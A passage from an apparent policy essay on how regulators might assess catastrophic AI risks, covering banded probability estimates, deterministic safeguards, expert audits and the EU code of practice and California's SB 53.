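Testing is much harder for the catastrophes that worry governments most. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent biological weapons attacks sets an upper bound on their frequency. By the 3/T rule, thirty years without an attack would put the 95% upper limit at about 0.1 attacks per year. But the rule assumes a constant rate, and the analyst is trying to find out whether AI has changed that rate.

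### Bands instead of exact probabilities

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a less precise method that adapts PRA to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. They look for hazards in each and trace how these could lead to harm, working forward from the system and backward from the harm. They record their assumptions and summarise the results in a report card.

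The assessors then place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, on scales that span many orders of magnitude. They can estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario as

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone does).

Suppose an assessor estimates a risk by multiplying three probabilities, and places the first between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.001 and 0.01, and the third between 0.01 and 0.1. The product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Using bands shows that the estimates are imprecise. But if a regulator's limit is one in 10,000, the assessor can't say whether the system meets it, and an applicant could settle the matter by arguing for a slightly lower band.

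The method addresses completeness better than the ransomware model because assessors start from the system's properties rather than from past attacks. Establishing that the resulting list is complete is still as hard as it was for reactors. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so a regulator would probably want an independent assessment.

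### Requirements that do not depend on a probability

Nuclear regulators can accept uncertain estimates partly because they also enforce deterministic requirements. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of other risks. It argues that regulators should treat AI the same way.

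Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can yet give strong guarantees about an AI model's behaviour, because its internal workings come from an automated training process that even the model's developers understand poorly. They therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove safe.

Until such systems exist, a regulator could require safeguards around the model, such as limits on who may use it and what it may connect to. An inspector could verify that a company has installed a filter against dangerous requests. But if determined users can get past the filter, as Murray and colleagues assume, its presence guarantees much less than a reactor's containment building does, and someone would still have to estimate how often it fails.

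Touzet and colleagues also propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the limits to policymakers because how much risk to tolerate is not a technical question. The arrangement resembles American reactor licensing, but the NRC's reviewers can compare an owner's PRA with an agreed standard.

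### What regulators have asked for

In the European Union, a code of practice accompanies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its provisions on severe risks apply to providers of the most advanced models. The code calls for these providers to model systemic risks (Measure 3.3) and to estimate them. The risks it names include cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

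The code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues report that specialists have not agreed on what the state of the art is. They find the same gap in California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and in the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. All three recommend assessing severe risks but largely leave the methods open.

Because providers can choose their method, one might ask human experts about ransomware while another uses simulated experts, and their estimates of the harm that AI adds could differ by a factor of ten. Both could describe their method as state of the art. An auditor could confirm that each provider had followed its own procedure, but not which estimate was closer to the truth.

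Murray and colleagues, who developed the ransomware model, advise against basing decisions on its exact numbers without further validation, though they consider the results useful for showing directions and setting priorities. The simulated estimates may not be reliable enough even for that, since the direction was doubtful in the espionage scenario.

Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, institutions that can keep risk models up to date, and tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more of a model than others. Restricting access makes sense because a detailed account of the easiest way to attack a power grid would help an attacker. But if only the provider and a regulator can see a model, the regulator will need enough specialists of its own to find errors like those in the ransomware model's task rankings.
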